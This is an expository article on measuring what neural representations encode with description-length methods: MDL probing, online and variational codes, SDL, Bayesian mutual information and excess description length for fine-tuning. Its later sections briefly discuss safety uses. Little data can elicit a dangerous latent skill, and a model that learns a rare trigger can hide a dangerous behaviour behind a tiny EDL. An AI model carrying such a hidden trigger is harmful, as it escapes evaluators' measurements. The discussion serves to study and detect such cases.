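The second term is the cross-entropy loss. The first depends on a code for decoders, which both parties must agree on before the sender sees the labels. In a usable code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so a codeword of ℓ bits takes up a share 2^−ℓ of the available space, and the shares cannot add up to more than 1. A code for decoders is therefore equivalent to a probability distribution over decoders, called a prior. A decoder with prior probability *q* takes −log₂ *q* bits to encode, and because the probabilities must sum to 1, shortening the codewords for some decoders lengthens those for others.

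The obvious way to encode a neural network is to use 32 bits for each weight, as computers usually do. The default probe in Voita and Titov's main experiment has 1,024 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and 45 outputs, one for each part of speech. That is about 2.07 million weights, or 66 million bits. The 950,028 labels in the training data can be sent in 5.2 million bits without a probe, so by this count sending the probe could never shorten the message.

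### The variational code

Most of the 66 million bits are wasted, because a probe usually works about as well when its weights are slightly off. In the variational code, training produces a probability distribution β over the weights instead of a single set of weights. The distribution is narrow for weights that must be exact and wide for the rest. The sender draws a set of weights θ from β and transmits it using a prior α. With *m* weights rounded to a precision ε, this takes −log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) bits.

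Drawing θ at random takes −log₂(β(θ)εᵐ) random bits, and the sender can take these from some other message that the receiver also needs. Once the receiver has all the labels, they can repeat the training, reconstruct β, and work out which random bits led to θ. They have then received part of the other message for free, so the sender subtracts those bits from the bill. This is the bits-back argument. The precision cancels, and the average net cost of the probe is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between β and the prior:

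KL(β ‖ α) = E_β[log₂ β(θ) − log₂ α(θ)].

Adding the average cost of the labels gives the variational codelength:

L_var = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β[Σ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Suppose a weight's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the labels don't constrain the weight, β can equal the prior, and encoding the weight takes 0 bits. If the labels require β to have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, encoding the weight takes 2.8 bits. Narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises this to 6.1 bits.

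Voita and Titov used a prior that favours weights near zero, so training also removes units the probe doesn't need. The variational codelength is an upper bound on the codelength from averaging the predictions of all possible probes, weighted by the prior. The two are equal only if β is the exact Bayesian posterior. Practical methods restrict β to simple distributions, which usually makes the code longer than necessary.

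### The online code

In the online code, also called prequential, the sender never transmits a decoder. The two parties agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights, the training procedure and a division of the labels into blocks. The sender transmits the first block at log₂ *K* bits per label, where *K* is the number of possible labels. Both parties then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue to the end:

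L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations).

Here t₁ is the size of the first block, and θᵢ is the probe trained on the first *i* blocks.

Suppose there are eight yes/no labels, in blocks of 2, 2 and 4. The first two take 1 bit each to encode. If the probe trained on them gives each label in the second block a probability of 0.75, those two take 0.83 bits together. If the retrained probe gives each of the last four a probability of 0.9, they take 0.61 bits together. The total is 3.44 bits, compared with 8 bits without a probe.

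The description length accounts for the decoder through the extra bits needed for the early labels, which the sender transmits before the probe predicts well. Suppose a probe trained on all eight labels gives each of them a probability of 0.95. A receiver who had this probe from the start would need only 0.59 bits, so the other 2.85 bits come from having to learn it. Voita and Titov interpret this difference as the size of the model. In their experiments, they split the data into blocks at 0.1 percent, then 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and so on, roughly doubling each time, so for the last block a probe trained on half of the labels encoded the other half.

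A researcher can compute the online code with an ordinary probe by training it several times on increasingly large subsets of the data. The variational code needs a special probe and a different loss function, but it directly measures how large a decoder the labels require.

### The experiments on ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on ELMo, comparing real part-of-speech tags with the control task that gives each word a random tag. Each cell below lists the real task first and the control task second. A kbit is a thousand bits.

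| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Variational code (kbits) | Online code (kbits) | Hidden units left after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 | 33 and 49 / 214 and 137 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 | 55 and 35 / 272 and 260 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 | 75 and 41 / 308 and 481 |

Layer 0 represents each word without its context. A word's control tag depends only on the word, so a probe can learn it from this layer. The real tag sometimes depends on context, which limits the probe's accuracy. Probes therefore predict the control tags more accurately than the real ones. But the control decoder has to contain an arbitrary tag for every word, and codelength includes the bits needed to specify those tags. With the online code, the control tags take 302 kbits and the real tags take 173.

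At layer 1, the code for the real tags is 96 kbits long, or about 0.1 bits per word, and the code for the control tags is more than five times as long. The difference comes from the size of the pruned probes. The probe for the real task kept 664 inputs and hidden layers of 55 and 35 units, or about 40,000 connections, while the control probe kept about 307,000. Hewitt and Liang had shrunk their probes by hand to expose memorising, whereas here training determined the size. The control code also gets longer from layer to layer, as would happen if the word's identity became harder to recover.

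A second set of experiments compared ELMo with a copy in which random matrices replaced all the weights above layer 0. On a larger part-of-speech dataset, a probe reached 97.8 percent accuracy on layer 1 of the trained network and 95.7 percent on layer 1 of the copy. The online codes were 192 and 294 kbits long, respectively. The code lengths differed more when the probe had to label phrases, such as noun phrases. The code was 570 kbits for layer 1 of the trained network and 1,081 kbits for layer 1 of the copy, not much less than the 1,149 kbits for layer 0.

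Voita and Titov also varied the probe, using one or two hidden layers and five widths from 50 to 1,000 units. In eight of these ten settings, accuracy on layer 0 was higher for the control task than for the real one, which they consider the wrong result. Both codes were shorter for the real task in all ten settings. Changing the random seed could change whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy. With one seed, their accuracies were 97.48 and 97.31 percent, and with another they were 97.38 and 97.48 percent. Layer 1 had the shorter codelength for all five seeds.

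Voita and Titov were surprised that the variational and online codes agreed so well, because Blier and Ollivier had found large differences between them on images. For the 60,000 training labels of MNIST (handwritten digits), the best variational code took 22.2 kbits and the best online code took 4.10 kbits. For the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the figures were 89.0 and 45.3 kbits. Voita and Titov suggest that a problem with the earlier variational method may explain these differences.

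The two codes also disagree in some of the paper's own results. One of the seven tasks in the comparison with the random network was to decide whether two phrases refer to the same thing. On this task, the variational code gave a shorter codelength for layer 2 of the random copy than for the trained network (54.3 kbits against 56.8), while the online code gave a shorter one for the trained network (55 kbits against 65). The codes also disagree about which of the trained network's two upper layers is better for recognising names and for classifying relations between words, although the margins are small. The large differences in these experiments are convincing because two quite different estimates reproduce them, but gaps of a few percent are not.

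### The four test cases

We can work out a two-part code exactly for the four toy cases. Suppose the sender and receiver have agreed on four decoder templates. One returns a single coordinate, another returns the exclusive-or of three coordinates, a third decrypts the activations with a 128-bit key, and the last gives every label even odds. The sender uses 2 bits to say which template it is using, and then has to fill it in.

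| Case | Bits to fill in the template | Bits for the labels | Total, with 2 bits for the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written-out | log₂ 64 = 6 | 0 | 8 |
| Parity | log₂ 41,664 ≈ 15.3 | 0 | about 17 |
| Enciphered | 128 | 0 | 130 |
| Coin-flip | 0 | 4,096 | 4,098 |

There are 41,664 ways to choose three coordinates out of 64. The description lengths match the intuitive order of the cases, with parity close to written-out and the enciphered case well above both. Unlike V-information, MDL counts the bits needed to describe the key. The enciphered case takes 130 bits, which is still far fewer than coin-flip, because the activations determine its labels.

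An online code can reproduce these totals without sending a decoder. The learner begins with every filled-in template, weighted by the same prior, discards those that the labels contradict, and predicts each label by weighted vote. The product of the probabilities it gives to the actual labels equals the prior probability of the decoder that survives, so in the parity case the sender uses 2 + 15.3 bits, almost all of them on the first labels. Once only one triple of coordinates is left, the remaining labels take no bits.

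In the enciphered case, this learner would have to keep track of 2¹²⁸ keys. A standard learner, such as an MLP trained by gradient descent, cannot feasibly do this, so it predicts the labels no better than chance. Its online code therefore stays near 4,096 bits, while the two-part code takes 130 bits.

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) studies online codes for fine-tuning language models, including the case where labels are truly random. With *k* equally likely labels, a learner that keeps its predictions near uniform has a code length of about *n* log *k* for *n* labels. A learner that memorises can have a longer code, since its confident predictions about new examples are often wrong. So for a standard learner, the enciphered and coin-flip cases are indistinguishable.

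A sender who already knows the key would need 130 bits. A researcher who has only the activations and the labels can't find the decoder that achieves this total, and a variational probe would also end up near 4,096 bits. The online code measures what someone can learn from the labels with a particular training procedure. This seems closer to what most people mean when they ask whether the network represents the concept in some usable form, but it treats a hidden relation as if it did not exist.

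The codelength for parity depends heavily on the learning procedure. Logistic regression never learns parity, so its online code is at least about 4,096 bits, while the weighted-vote learner's is about 17 bits. An MLP can represent parity, but gradient descent may need a large share of the labels to find the right three coordinates, so the MLP's codelength could fall almost anywhere between those figures.

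### Choosing the prior

In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues object that any MDL result depends on the prior, and that a researcher can "hack" the prior to favour whichever probes they like. This is easy to do in the test cases. Suppose a new code uses the codeword 0 for one particular decryptor with the right key built in, and adds a 1 to the front of every codeword in the old code. The description length is now 1 bit for the enciphered case, 9 for written-out, about 18 for parity and 4,099 for coin-flip. The enciphered concept is now the most accessible of the four, and the new code is as valid as the old one.

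Choosing the templates meant choosing a prior. Anyone who had to send the decryption routine as well as the key would have to count the routine's length too. The table left that length out because the parties had agreed on the routine in advance.

The online code has no explicit prior, but the learning procedure plays the same role, so the problem remains. Grünwald and Roos give the example of a learner that predicts the next yes/no label from the frequency of yes so far, using the estimate (number of yes labels + ½) / (number of labels + 1). For every sequence, its online code is identical to a Bayesian code with a particular prior over frequencies. A balanced coin-flip sequence of 4,096 labels takes about 4,102 bits, 6 more than if the frequency were known in advance. For neural networks, the implied prior usually can't be written down, but it is implicit in the starting weights and the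 optimiser. A network whose starting weights already contain the key would encode the enciphered labels in very few bits.

In its review of MDL, the 2023 paper *Evaluating Representations with Readout Model Switching* also notes that the online code depends on choosing a suitable way to estimate parameters from past data. Donoway and colleagues' measure is the online codelength minus the codelength the final model would need for the same number of new labels. They state as a formal proposition that this measure can differ between training algorithms on the same data. For example, a high learning rate might give a better final model but worse predictions early on. They call this dependence "not a defect but a feature", because procedures do differ in how efficiently they learn. That is a fair defence if the question is about a procedure, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know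 about the activations. The order of the examples also changes the codelength, though shuffling them at random leaves its expected value the same.

Grünwald and Roos describe a code that, in its original form, has no prior within a family of decoders. It takes the highest probability that any decoder in the family gives to the actual labels and divides it by the sum of these highest probabilities over all possible label sequences. The logarithm of that sum is the family's complexity. The complexity is 6 bits for the 64 single-coordinate decoders, 15.3 for the triples, and 128 for the decryptors with all possible keys, the same as in the table above. But it is 0 for a family that contains only the decryptor with the right key. The result now depends on the choice of family instead of the choice of prior, which brings back the problem with V.

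The stability that Voita and Titov observed only partly answers the objection. Their ten settings varied the depth and width of an MLP, but not the variational prior or the optimiser, and none of the probes was linear. Some of the codelengths also varied widely. On layer 0, the online code for the real task stayed between 163 and 173 kbits, but the code for the control task ranged from 275 to 438 kbits. The real task still had the shorter code in every setting.

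That order would hold under most other priors. For any code fixed before the random tags are drawn, the chance of beating the ideal codelength for those tags by *k* bits is at most 2^−k. A prior can give an arbitrary table of tags a short code only if someone has written the table into it. The same bound limits hacking more generally. If a researcher commits to a code in advance and it saves 100 bits on the labels, chance is not a plausible explanation, however odd the prior.

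Comparisons between two real regularities have no such protection. Layers 1 and 2 of ELMo differ by 18 kbits in the variational code for part-of-speech tags. The pruned probes have about 40,000 and 61,000 connections, so a prior that shortened the code by 0.85 bits per connection would remove the gap if nothing else changed. The online code has a different implicit prior and its results agree, which is some evidence that the layers really differ. But both codes used MLPs, and the experiments don't rule out a reasonable prior that would reverse the order, as changing a single codeword did in the toy cases.

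Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, use the data to choose the probe's prior. They score each pair of a representation and a probe by its Bayesian evidence, the probability of the labels averaged over the probe's prior. The negative logarithm of this evidence is a codelength, and they note the close connection to MDL probing. For each representation, they select the best probe from a set that includes linear and nonlinear probes, with varying penalties on large weights. Across 28 tasks, random representations never scored higher than pretrained ones. A linear probe was enough for random representations, while BERT sometimes needed a nonlinear one. On some tasks fastText, which ignores context, scored higher than BERT.

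Selecting the prior this way removes an arbitrary choice of ordinary probe and lets us compare representations using the probe that suits each one, but the result still depends on the set of priors. If the set included a prior that put all its weight on the decryptor with the right key, the method would select it for the enciphered case and give a codelength of 0. Immer and colleagues also have a different goal from that of most probing work. They want to know how much a representation helps a model learn a task, and for that purpose it is natural to condition on a realistic set of probes.

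### Regret and the size of the decoder

The regret is the difference between the online codelength and the codelength of the same labels under the final decoder. Blier and Ollivier, like Voita and Titov, informally treated it as the part of the message that describes the model. It was unclear whether this was more than a figure of speech, because an online code encodes only labels, not parameters. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least as large as a description length of the trained parameters.

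The proof uses a distribution *T*. Keep the activations *X* fixed, draw the labels *Y* again and again from their true distribution P(Y | X), and train a decoder θ each time. *T* describes how labels and trained decoders vary together. Write Q_θ(Y | X) for the probability that the final decoder gives to the whole set of training labels, and Q_on(Y | X) for the probability that corresponds to the online code. The regret is then

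R = log₂ Q_θ(Y | X) − log₂ Q_on(Y | X).

The theorem assumes that

Q_θ(Y | X) ≥ T(Y | X, θ).

On the right is the probability that *Y* were the labels, given that training produced θ. By Bayes' rule it equals P(Y | X) T(θ | X, Y) / T(θ | X). Substituting this into the regret gives

R ≥ log₂ [T(θ | X, Y) / T(θ | X)] + log₂ [P(Y | X) / Q_on(Y | X)].

The average of the last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative and can be dropped. If training is deterministic, T(θ | X, Y) is 1, and the average of what remains is the entropy of θ given X. This is the number of bits needed to specify the decoder in a code tailored to the decoders that this procedure produces from these activations. If training is random, the bits-back argument applies again, and the result is the mutual information between the labels and the decoder.

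The assumption tends to hold when the decoder fits its training labels almost perfectly and many sets of labels would have led to the same decoder. It fails when the decoder underfits, and it can fail when the decoder memorises so thoroughly that the labels can be identified from its weights. Nobody can check it directly for a real network, because *T* has no known formula.

Yang and colleagues instead tested one consequence, that regret should track the gap between training and test performance. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.25 for a rival estimate of the information stored in the weights. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, three of 99 networks, all badly underfitted, had negative regret, which cannot bound any description length. The experiments did not include probes or transformers.

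For probing, the theorem ties regret to the information the decoder takes from labels that the activations leave undetermined, not to the length of the decoder's rule. With the activations fixed, the mutual information between labels and decoder cannot exceed the entropy of the labels given the activations. That entropy is zero in the written-out, parity and enciphered cases. Redrawing the labels gives the same labels, and deterministic training then gives the same decoder, so the description length in the theorem is 0 bits for all three, not 6, 15.3 and 128. Recovering the 6 bits of the written-out case would require choosing the coordinate at random before each redraw, which amounts to putting a prior on concepts. In the coin-flip case, a decoder that memorises every label has a description length of 4,096 bits by this measure.

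### A current use

Recent studies mostly use the online code. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, apply it to explanations that mark which input words influenced a model's answer. They measure how many bits per answer a probe needs to tell, from the scores of the top five words, whether the model answered from a supplied passage or from memory. They also report mutual information, but added the codelength because the mutual information estimate doesn't penalize complexity and tends to overfit.

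Pagani, Cominelli and colleagues (2026), in *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction*, probe activations directly. Chronos-Bolt is a model from Amazon that forecasts time series. The study fed it pure sine waves between 2 and 250 Hz and trained probes to tell on which side of a threshold the frequency lay, using seven different divisions of the range. It placed probes after each of the model's four decoder blocks (the stages that produce the forecast) and after the output layer, and reported the saving

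1 − L_online / L_uniform,

where L_uniform is the cost of guessing. A saving near 1 means that the labels cost almost nothing.

The saving was close to 1 after all four blocks but lower after the output layer, especially for the divisions at low frequencies, where accuracy fell as far as 86 percent. With random labels the saving was zero or negative, because fitting noise made the description slightly longer than guessing would. Frequency is thus easier to learn from the model's intermediate activations than from its output, at least for these probes and these very simple signals.

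Pagani and colleagues chose the probe's training settings by running 100 trials and keeping the settings that gave the shortest codelength. Because this choice depended on the labels, the sender would strictly have to tell the receiver which trial was chosen. That adds at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is negligible when there are thousands of labels. Searching through 2¹²⁸ decryptors and reporting only the best one would leave 128 bits uncounted in the same way.

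## How much labelled data the decoder needs

A codelength includes the bits that describe the decoder, which are sent once, and the bits sent for each label. In the parity case, the two-part code uses about 17 bits for the decoder whether there are 50 labels or 5 million, which is 0.35 bits per label for 50 labels and 0.004 for 4,096. In the enciphered case, describing the decryptor takes 130 bits. This is more than it takes to send 100 labels directly, so the shortest message for 100 labels leaves the decryptor out. For a million labels, the decryptor adds 0.00013 bits per label. As the number of labels grows, the number of bits saved per label in these cases approaches the V-information for the same decoders.

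Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, work out when a longer decoder becomes worthwhile. For *N* labels, the expected codelength with a decoder *p* is, apart from a term that is the same for every decoder,

L(p) + N × D(p).

Here L(p) is the decoder's description length, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that come from using *p*'s probabilities instead of the true ones. A longer but more accurate decoder *q* gives a shorter total once

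N > [L(q) − L(p)] / [D(p) − D(q)].

Suppose we add an activation to the parity case that matches the label 90 percent of the time. Reading that activation takes 8 bits plus 0.47 bits per label, so the exclusive-or gives a shorter message only after about 20 labels. In the enciphered case, the decryptor would give a shorter message than the same kind of activation only after about 260 labels.

Marty and colleagues tested this account on networks trained to classify handwritten digits as above or below 5. The networks could use the digit's shape, its simple but unreliable colour, or an informative but hard-to-learn watermark from a bank of random patterns. As the training data grew, the networks switched between features in the order that the codelengths predicted. A probe trained on a few hundred labels and another trained on a hundred thousand may therefore use different features from the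 same activations.

### The loss-data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, use a loss-data curve to show how a probe's codelength depends on the number of labelled training examples, *n*. For each *n*, they train probes on different sets of *n* examples and measure each probe's average codelength on new examples. L(n) is the mean of these averages, and the curve plots it against *n*.

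Earlier measures are simple functions of this curve. A probe's held-out loss is the height of the curve at one value of *n*. If the probe is retrained after every label, the online codelength is the area under the curve up to *n*. Mutual information depends on the height the curve approaches as *n* goes to infinity, provided the probe is flexible enough to match the true probabilities.

If two curves cross, the ranking of the representations depends on *n*. In Whitney and colleagues' example, the label is the parity of an unknown subset of *d* input bits. One representation is the raw bits, and the other is a single bit that equals the label except for random errors. With an error rate of 10 percent, a probe that reads the noisy bit and knows the error rate has a loss of 0.47 bits from the start and never improves. For the raw bits, each label gives a linear equation about the subset, and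 a learner can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination. The loss on a label is 1 bit if the earlier examples don't determine it and zero if they do. With *d* = 64, the loss stays close to 1 bit for nearly 64 labels and then drops quickly to zero.

Held-out loss is therefore lower with the noisy bit up to about 64 labels and lower with the raw bits after that. The raw bits give the shorter codelength only later, because codelength still includes the early labels, which take many bits to encode with the raw bits. The labels take 64 bits in total with the raw bits, and the noisy bit's total passes 64 only at about 137 labels. Between 64 and 137 labels, the raw bits have the lower held-out loss but the noisy bit has the shorter codelength.

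### Surplus description length and sample complexity

Whitney and colleagues propose fixing the loss instead of the number of labels. The researcher chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which a probe counts as having solved the task. The ε sample complexity is the smallest number of labels that brings the loss down to ε:

εSC = min { n : L(n) ≤ ε }.

Surplus description length (SDL) adds up the loss above the tolerance:

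SDL = Σ max(0, L(i) − ε), for i from 1 to infinity.

SDL is the area between the loss-data curve and a horizontal line at height ε. Once the loss has fallen to ε, more labels don't change SDL, as long as the loss doesn't rise again. If the data run out before the loss reaches ε, the researcher can report only a lower bound on SDL, which guards against ranking representations too early.

Whitney and colleagues tried both measures on part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, using Voita and Titov's probe. The losses and codelengths below are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

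| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online codelength, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Online codelength, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
| SDL, ε = 0.1 | over 40,883 | 2,765 | 7,070 |
| ε sample complexity, ε = 0.1 | over 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest codelength with 461 labels, even though it represents words without their context, but the longest with 474,838. SDL separates the two upper layers more sharply than codelength does, since layer 2's SDL is 2.6 times layer 1's and its codelength is 1.24 times layer 1's. Most of the codelength for a large dataset is loss that even the final probe can't remove. At layer 1, the final loss of 0.08 nats per label accounts for about 38,000 of the 52,649 nats over 474,838 labels.

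The same reversal occurred on MNIST, where the candidates were raw pixels, features from a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, and features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild images. With 60 labels, the autoencoder had the shortest codelength, at 94 nats against 123 for the CIFAR-10 features and 147 for pixels. With 31,936 labels, the CIFAR-10 features had the shortest, at 2,165 nats against 4,898 for the autoencoder and 5,002 for pixels. By then probes on pixels had a lower loss than probes on the autoencoder's features, but the autoencoder's codelength was still slightly shorter because its loss had been lower when labels were few. The CIFAR-10 features reached a loss of 0.1 after 3,395 labels, while pixels needed the whole dataset to reach it and the autoencoder's features never did.

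The experimenter chooses the tolerance, just as they choose the family V or the prior in MDL probing, and this choice can also reverse a ranking. In the example with 64 raw bits, a tolerance of 0.5 bits gives the noisy bit an SDL of zero and the raw bits an SDL of about 31 bits. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, the noisy bit has an infinite SDL and the raw bits have an SDL of about 56 bits. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the full raw dataset and using its held-out loss as ε. They acknowledge that both measures still depend on the probe's training algorithm. In the enciphered case, an MLP trained by gradient descent would yield only lower bounds.

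### Bayesian mutual information

Pimentel and Cotterell also use limited data to define ease of extraction. Most probing work restricts the probe, but they restrict what the observer knows about the task. Their observer is a Bayesian agent, which has a family of decoders with parameters θ and a prior over θ. After *N* labelled examples, written d_N, the agent predicts new labels by averaging over its decoders, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Its Bayesian mutual information is

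I_θ(R → T | d_N) = H_θ(T | d_N) − H_θ(T | R, d_N).

Each H_θ is the average codelength of labels from the true distribution under the agent's predictions, which it makes without the activations in the first term and with them in the second. The difference is how many bits per label the activations save the agent after it has learned from those *N* examples.

If the agent starts with the same predictions whether or not it sees the activations, the Bayesian mutual information is zero at *N* = 0. With unlimited data and under standard conditions, it converges to the V-information for the agent's decoders, or to Shannon's mutual information if one of them gives the true probabilities. With less data, it can be negative. Suppose an agent with no data expects an irrelevant bit to match a coin-flip label with probability 2/3. Its average codelength is 1.085 bits when it sees the bit and 1 bit when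 it doesn't, so the Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits. Like V-information, Bayesian mutual information doesn't satisfy the data processing inequality.

Pimentel and Cotterell trained probes on 50 amounts of data, from a single example to a full set of annotated sentences, in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish. For English part-of-speech tags, random word vectors slowly caught up with fastText, as the theory predicts, because both identify the word. ALBERT, a relative of BERT with fewer parameters, made the most information available in English. When probes had little data for labelling English grammatical relations, the measured information was negative for BERT and its relatives but positive for fastText, because the long activation vectors and weak prior let the probes overfit. The probes only approximate a Bayesian agent, since they used the single most probable set of weights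 instead of averaging over all possible weights.

An exact Bayesian agent has unlimited computing power. In the enciphered case, an agent with a uniform prior over keys would rise from 0 to 1 bit after roughly 128 labels. The cipher therefore looks like a somewhat harder version of parity when we count only the labels needed. Trained probes have limited computing power, but the definition doesn't account for that limit.

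Pimentel and Cotterell also use the Bayesian view to show that SDL can grow without limit when the tolerance equals the entropy of the labels given the input, a case Whitney and colleagues describe as bounded. With this tolerance, SDL is the information the dataset gives the agent about θ. If θ is continuous, that information grows without limit because more data locate θ ever more precisely. For example, when a learner estimates the frequency of yes labels, its excess loss after *i* labels is roughly proportional to 1/*i*, and the sum of 1/*i* diverges slowly. The 6 extra bits for 4,096 labels become about 7 for 16,384. SDL stays bounded if the tolerance is strictly above the entropy and the learner's loss eventually reaches that tolerance.

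*Requential Coding* (2026) avoids subtracting an entropy by encoding the model itself. A student model generates candidate training samples, a stronger teacher model selects which ones to train on, and the code records only the selections. The code's length depends on neither the number of parameters nor the entropy of the data. The method applies to generative models, and the paper's experiments use transformers trained on text and images and do not include probes.

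### Excess description length

The same accounting applies when the learner is a whole language model. When developers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of a particular task, the training may elicit a skill the model already had or teach it a new one. Donoway and colleagues argue that the difference matters for safety, because someone with little data could bring out a dangerous skill that is already there. The model's score before fine-tuning isn't enough to tell which happened, since a hidden skill and a missing one can produce the same score.

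They measure what the model learns by its excess description length (EDL):

EDL = L_online − n × L_test.

Here L_online is the online codelength of the *n* training labels on the model's first pass through them, and L_test is the final model's average codelength on new examples. In the earlier example with eight labels, L_online was 3.44 bits. Suppose the final probe assigned a probability of 0.95 to each training label but assigns only 0.9 to each new label. Then L_test is 0.152 bits, and the EDL is 3.44 − 8 × 0.152, or about 2.2 bits.

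The regret for the same example was 2.85 bits, because regret subtracts the final probe's loss on the training labels, which is lower than its loss on new ones. EDL therefore leaves out learning that helps only on the training set. Yang and colleagues object that EDL needs test data and so doesn't measure complexity from training alone. But the test data is an advantage when judging whether a model has learned something general.

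Donoway and colleagues define SDL slightly differently from Whitney and colleagues. They subtract *n* × L*, where L* is the lowest expected loss that any setting of the model's parameters could achieve. This gives

EDL = SDL − n × (L_test − L*),

so EDL is never larger than SDL and equals it when training finds an optimal model. If the best possible probe in the eight-label example gave new labels a probability of 0.97, the SDL would be 3.1 bits. L* is usually unknown, whereas anyone with a test set can estimate L_test.

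EDL is non-negative on average if training is population-monotonic, meaning that no update increases the expected loss on new data. On average, the online codelength is the sum of the model's expected losses on new data just before each update. EDL subtracts the final model's expected loss from each of these losses, and if no update increases the loss, none of the differences is negative. The condition can fail if the learning rate is too high or if training continues after the model has begun to memorise. In the coin-flip case, suppose a model predicts probabilities near one half on the first pass, then memorises the labels in later passes and ends up 90 percent confident about new examples. Its test loss is 1.74 bits per label, and its EDL for 4,096 labels is about −3,000 bits.

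Sampling error is also a problem when the claim concerns only a few bits. If the loss on individual labels has a standard deviation of 1 bit and the training and test sets each contain 1,000 labels, the standard error of the EDL is about 45 bits. A small EDL is easier to establish with a small training set and a large test set.

### What counts as learning in simple cases

Donoway and colleagues use toy models to show how EDL behaves. If the labels are random, the model can't compress new labels, so the expected EDL should be zero. They state this proposition without conditions, but they assume in the argument for it that the model's predictions stay close to uniform. That assumption matters because the overconfident model above violates it.

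A single label can rule out many hypotheses. Suppose a learner considers eight rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts yes for a certain input. A yes label takes 3 bits to encode and leaves one rule, while a no label takes 0.19 bits and leaves seven. Weighted by the probabilities the learner assigns to each label, the average is 0.54 bits. Donoway and colleagues' formal result covers a narrower case, in which exactly one rule fits the observed label and equal numbers of rules predict each possible label, so there are as many labels as rules. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, although they also write that a label with little entropy can have high mutual information with the rule. A yes/no label therefore gives at most 1 bit about the rule on average. In language-model training, however, the label may be a long written answer, which can contain hundreds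 of bits.

A rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs lowers the average loss by πΔ, which is small when those inputs are rare. For example, if a model learns to recognise a trigger that appears in one input in 10,000, and this saves 5 bits each time, the average loss falls by only 0.0005 bits, so the EDL can be tiny even if the new behaviour is dangerous.

Learning a format can also look like learning a skill. A model that must write "The answer is 12" instead of "12" quickly learns the phrase, so its loss drops before it gets better at the task. The EDL per example can then fall as the model learns the format and rise again when it starts to learn the task. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

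A further model represents a skill with *K* separate components, each of which the learner picks up from one example and each of which saves Δ bits when it applies. If examples draw on the components at random, then after *n* examples the expected EDL is approximately

KΔ [1 − (1 + n/K) e^(−n/K)].

For 100 components worth 1 bit each, the EDL per example is 0.05 bits after 10 examples, peaks at 0.30 after about 179, and falls to 0.10 after 1,000. It starts low because the components learned from early examples rarely come up again in a small dataset, and it falls later because new examples repeat what the model already knows. Donoway and colleagues take an initial rise in EDL per example as a sign of teaching and a steady decline as a sign of elicitation.

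### Experiments on elicitation and teaching

Donoway and colleagues summarise companion experiments on arithmetic and reasoning tasks with Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. EDL per token fell steadily with dataset size in elicitation but rose at first in teaching. Randomly permuting the labels reduced EDL to nearly zero. When the experimenters first taught a model multiplication in operator notation, a later task changed from teaching to elicitation, and the information it needed fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between different tasks, because the later task stayed the same.

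The experiments also compared full fine-tuning with methods that train only a small number of parameters. These methods began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits of EDL per trainable parameter in elicitation, and at more than 1 bit per parameter in teaching. *Bits That Count* uses the same measure and finds that a few bits from a single example can often bring a model to a large fraction of its best performance.

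Other studies count the parameters trained. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95 percent of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to 91 percent accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by adjusting 13 parameters totalling 26 bytes.

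Those 26 bytes, or 208 bits, are a description length for the change to the model, given the original model and the method for applying the change. This length doesn't include the information that training used to find the 13 values. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Training on worked examples instead required updates 100 to 1,000 times larger for the same performance, so the number of bits depends on the training method as well as on what the model had already learned.

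### From few bits to prior knowledge

If a few bits are enough to produce a skill, the new behaviour was easy to specify from that starting point. This may be because the model already contained the knowledge, or because the missing piece was short.

The enciphered case distinguishes these possibilities. Suppose a model can carry out the decryption but doesn't have the key. Supplying the 128-bit key raises its accuracy from 50 to 100 percent on every message, and the key is smaller than Morris and colleagues' update. The model already had the decryption routine, so the key was the only new knowledge. New knowledge can take even fewer bits. Learning which of two buildings a document is in takes 1 bit, and the weighted-vote learner, which has no previous training, needs about 17 bits to learn parity.

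The shape of the EDL curve doesn't solve this problem. If a new rule has only one component, the learner picks it up from the first example and later examples add nothing. EDL per example then falls from the start, which is the supposed sign of elicitation.

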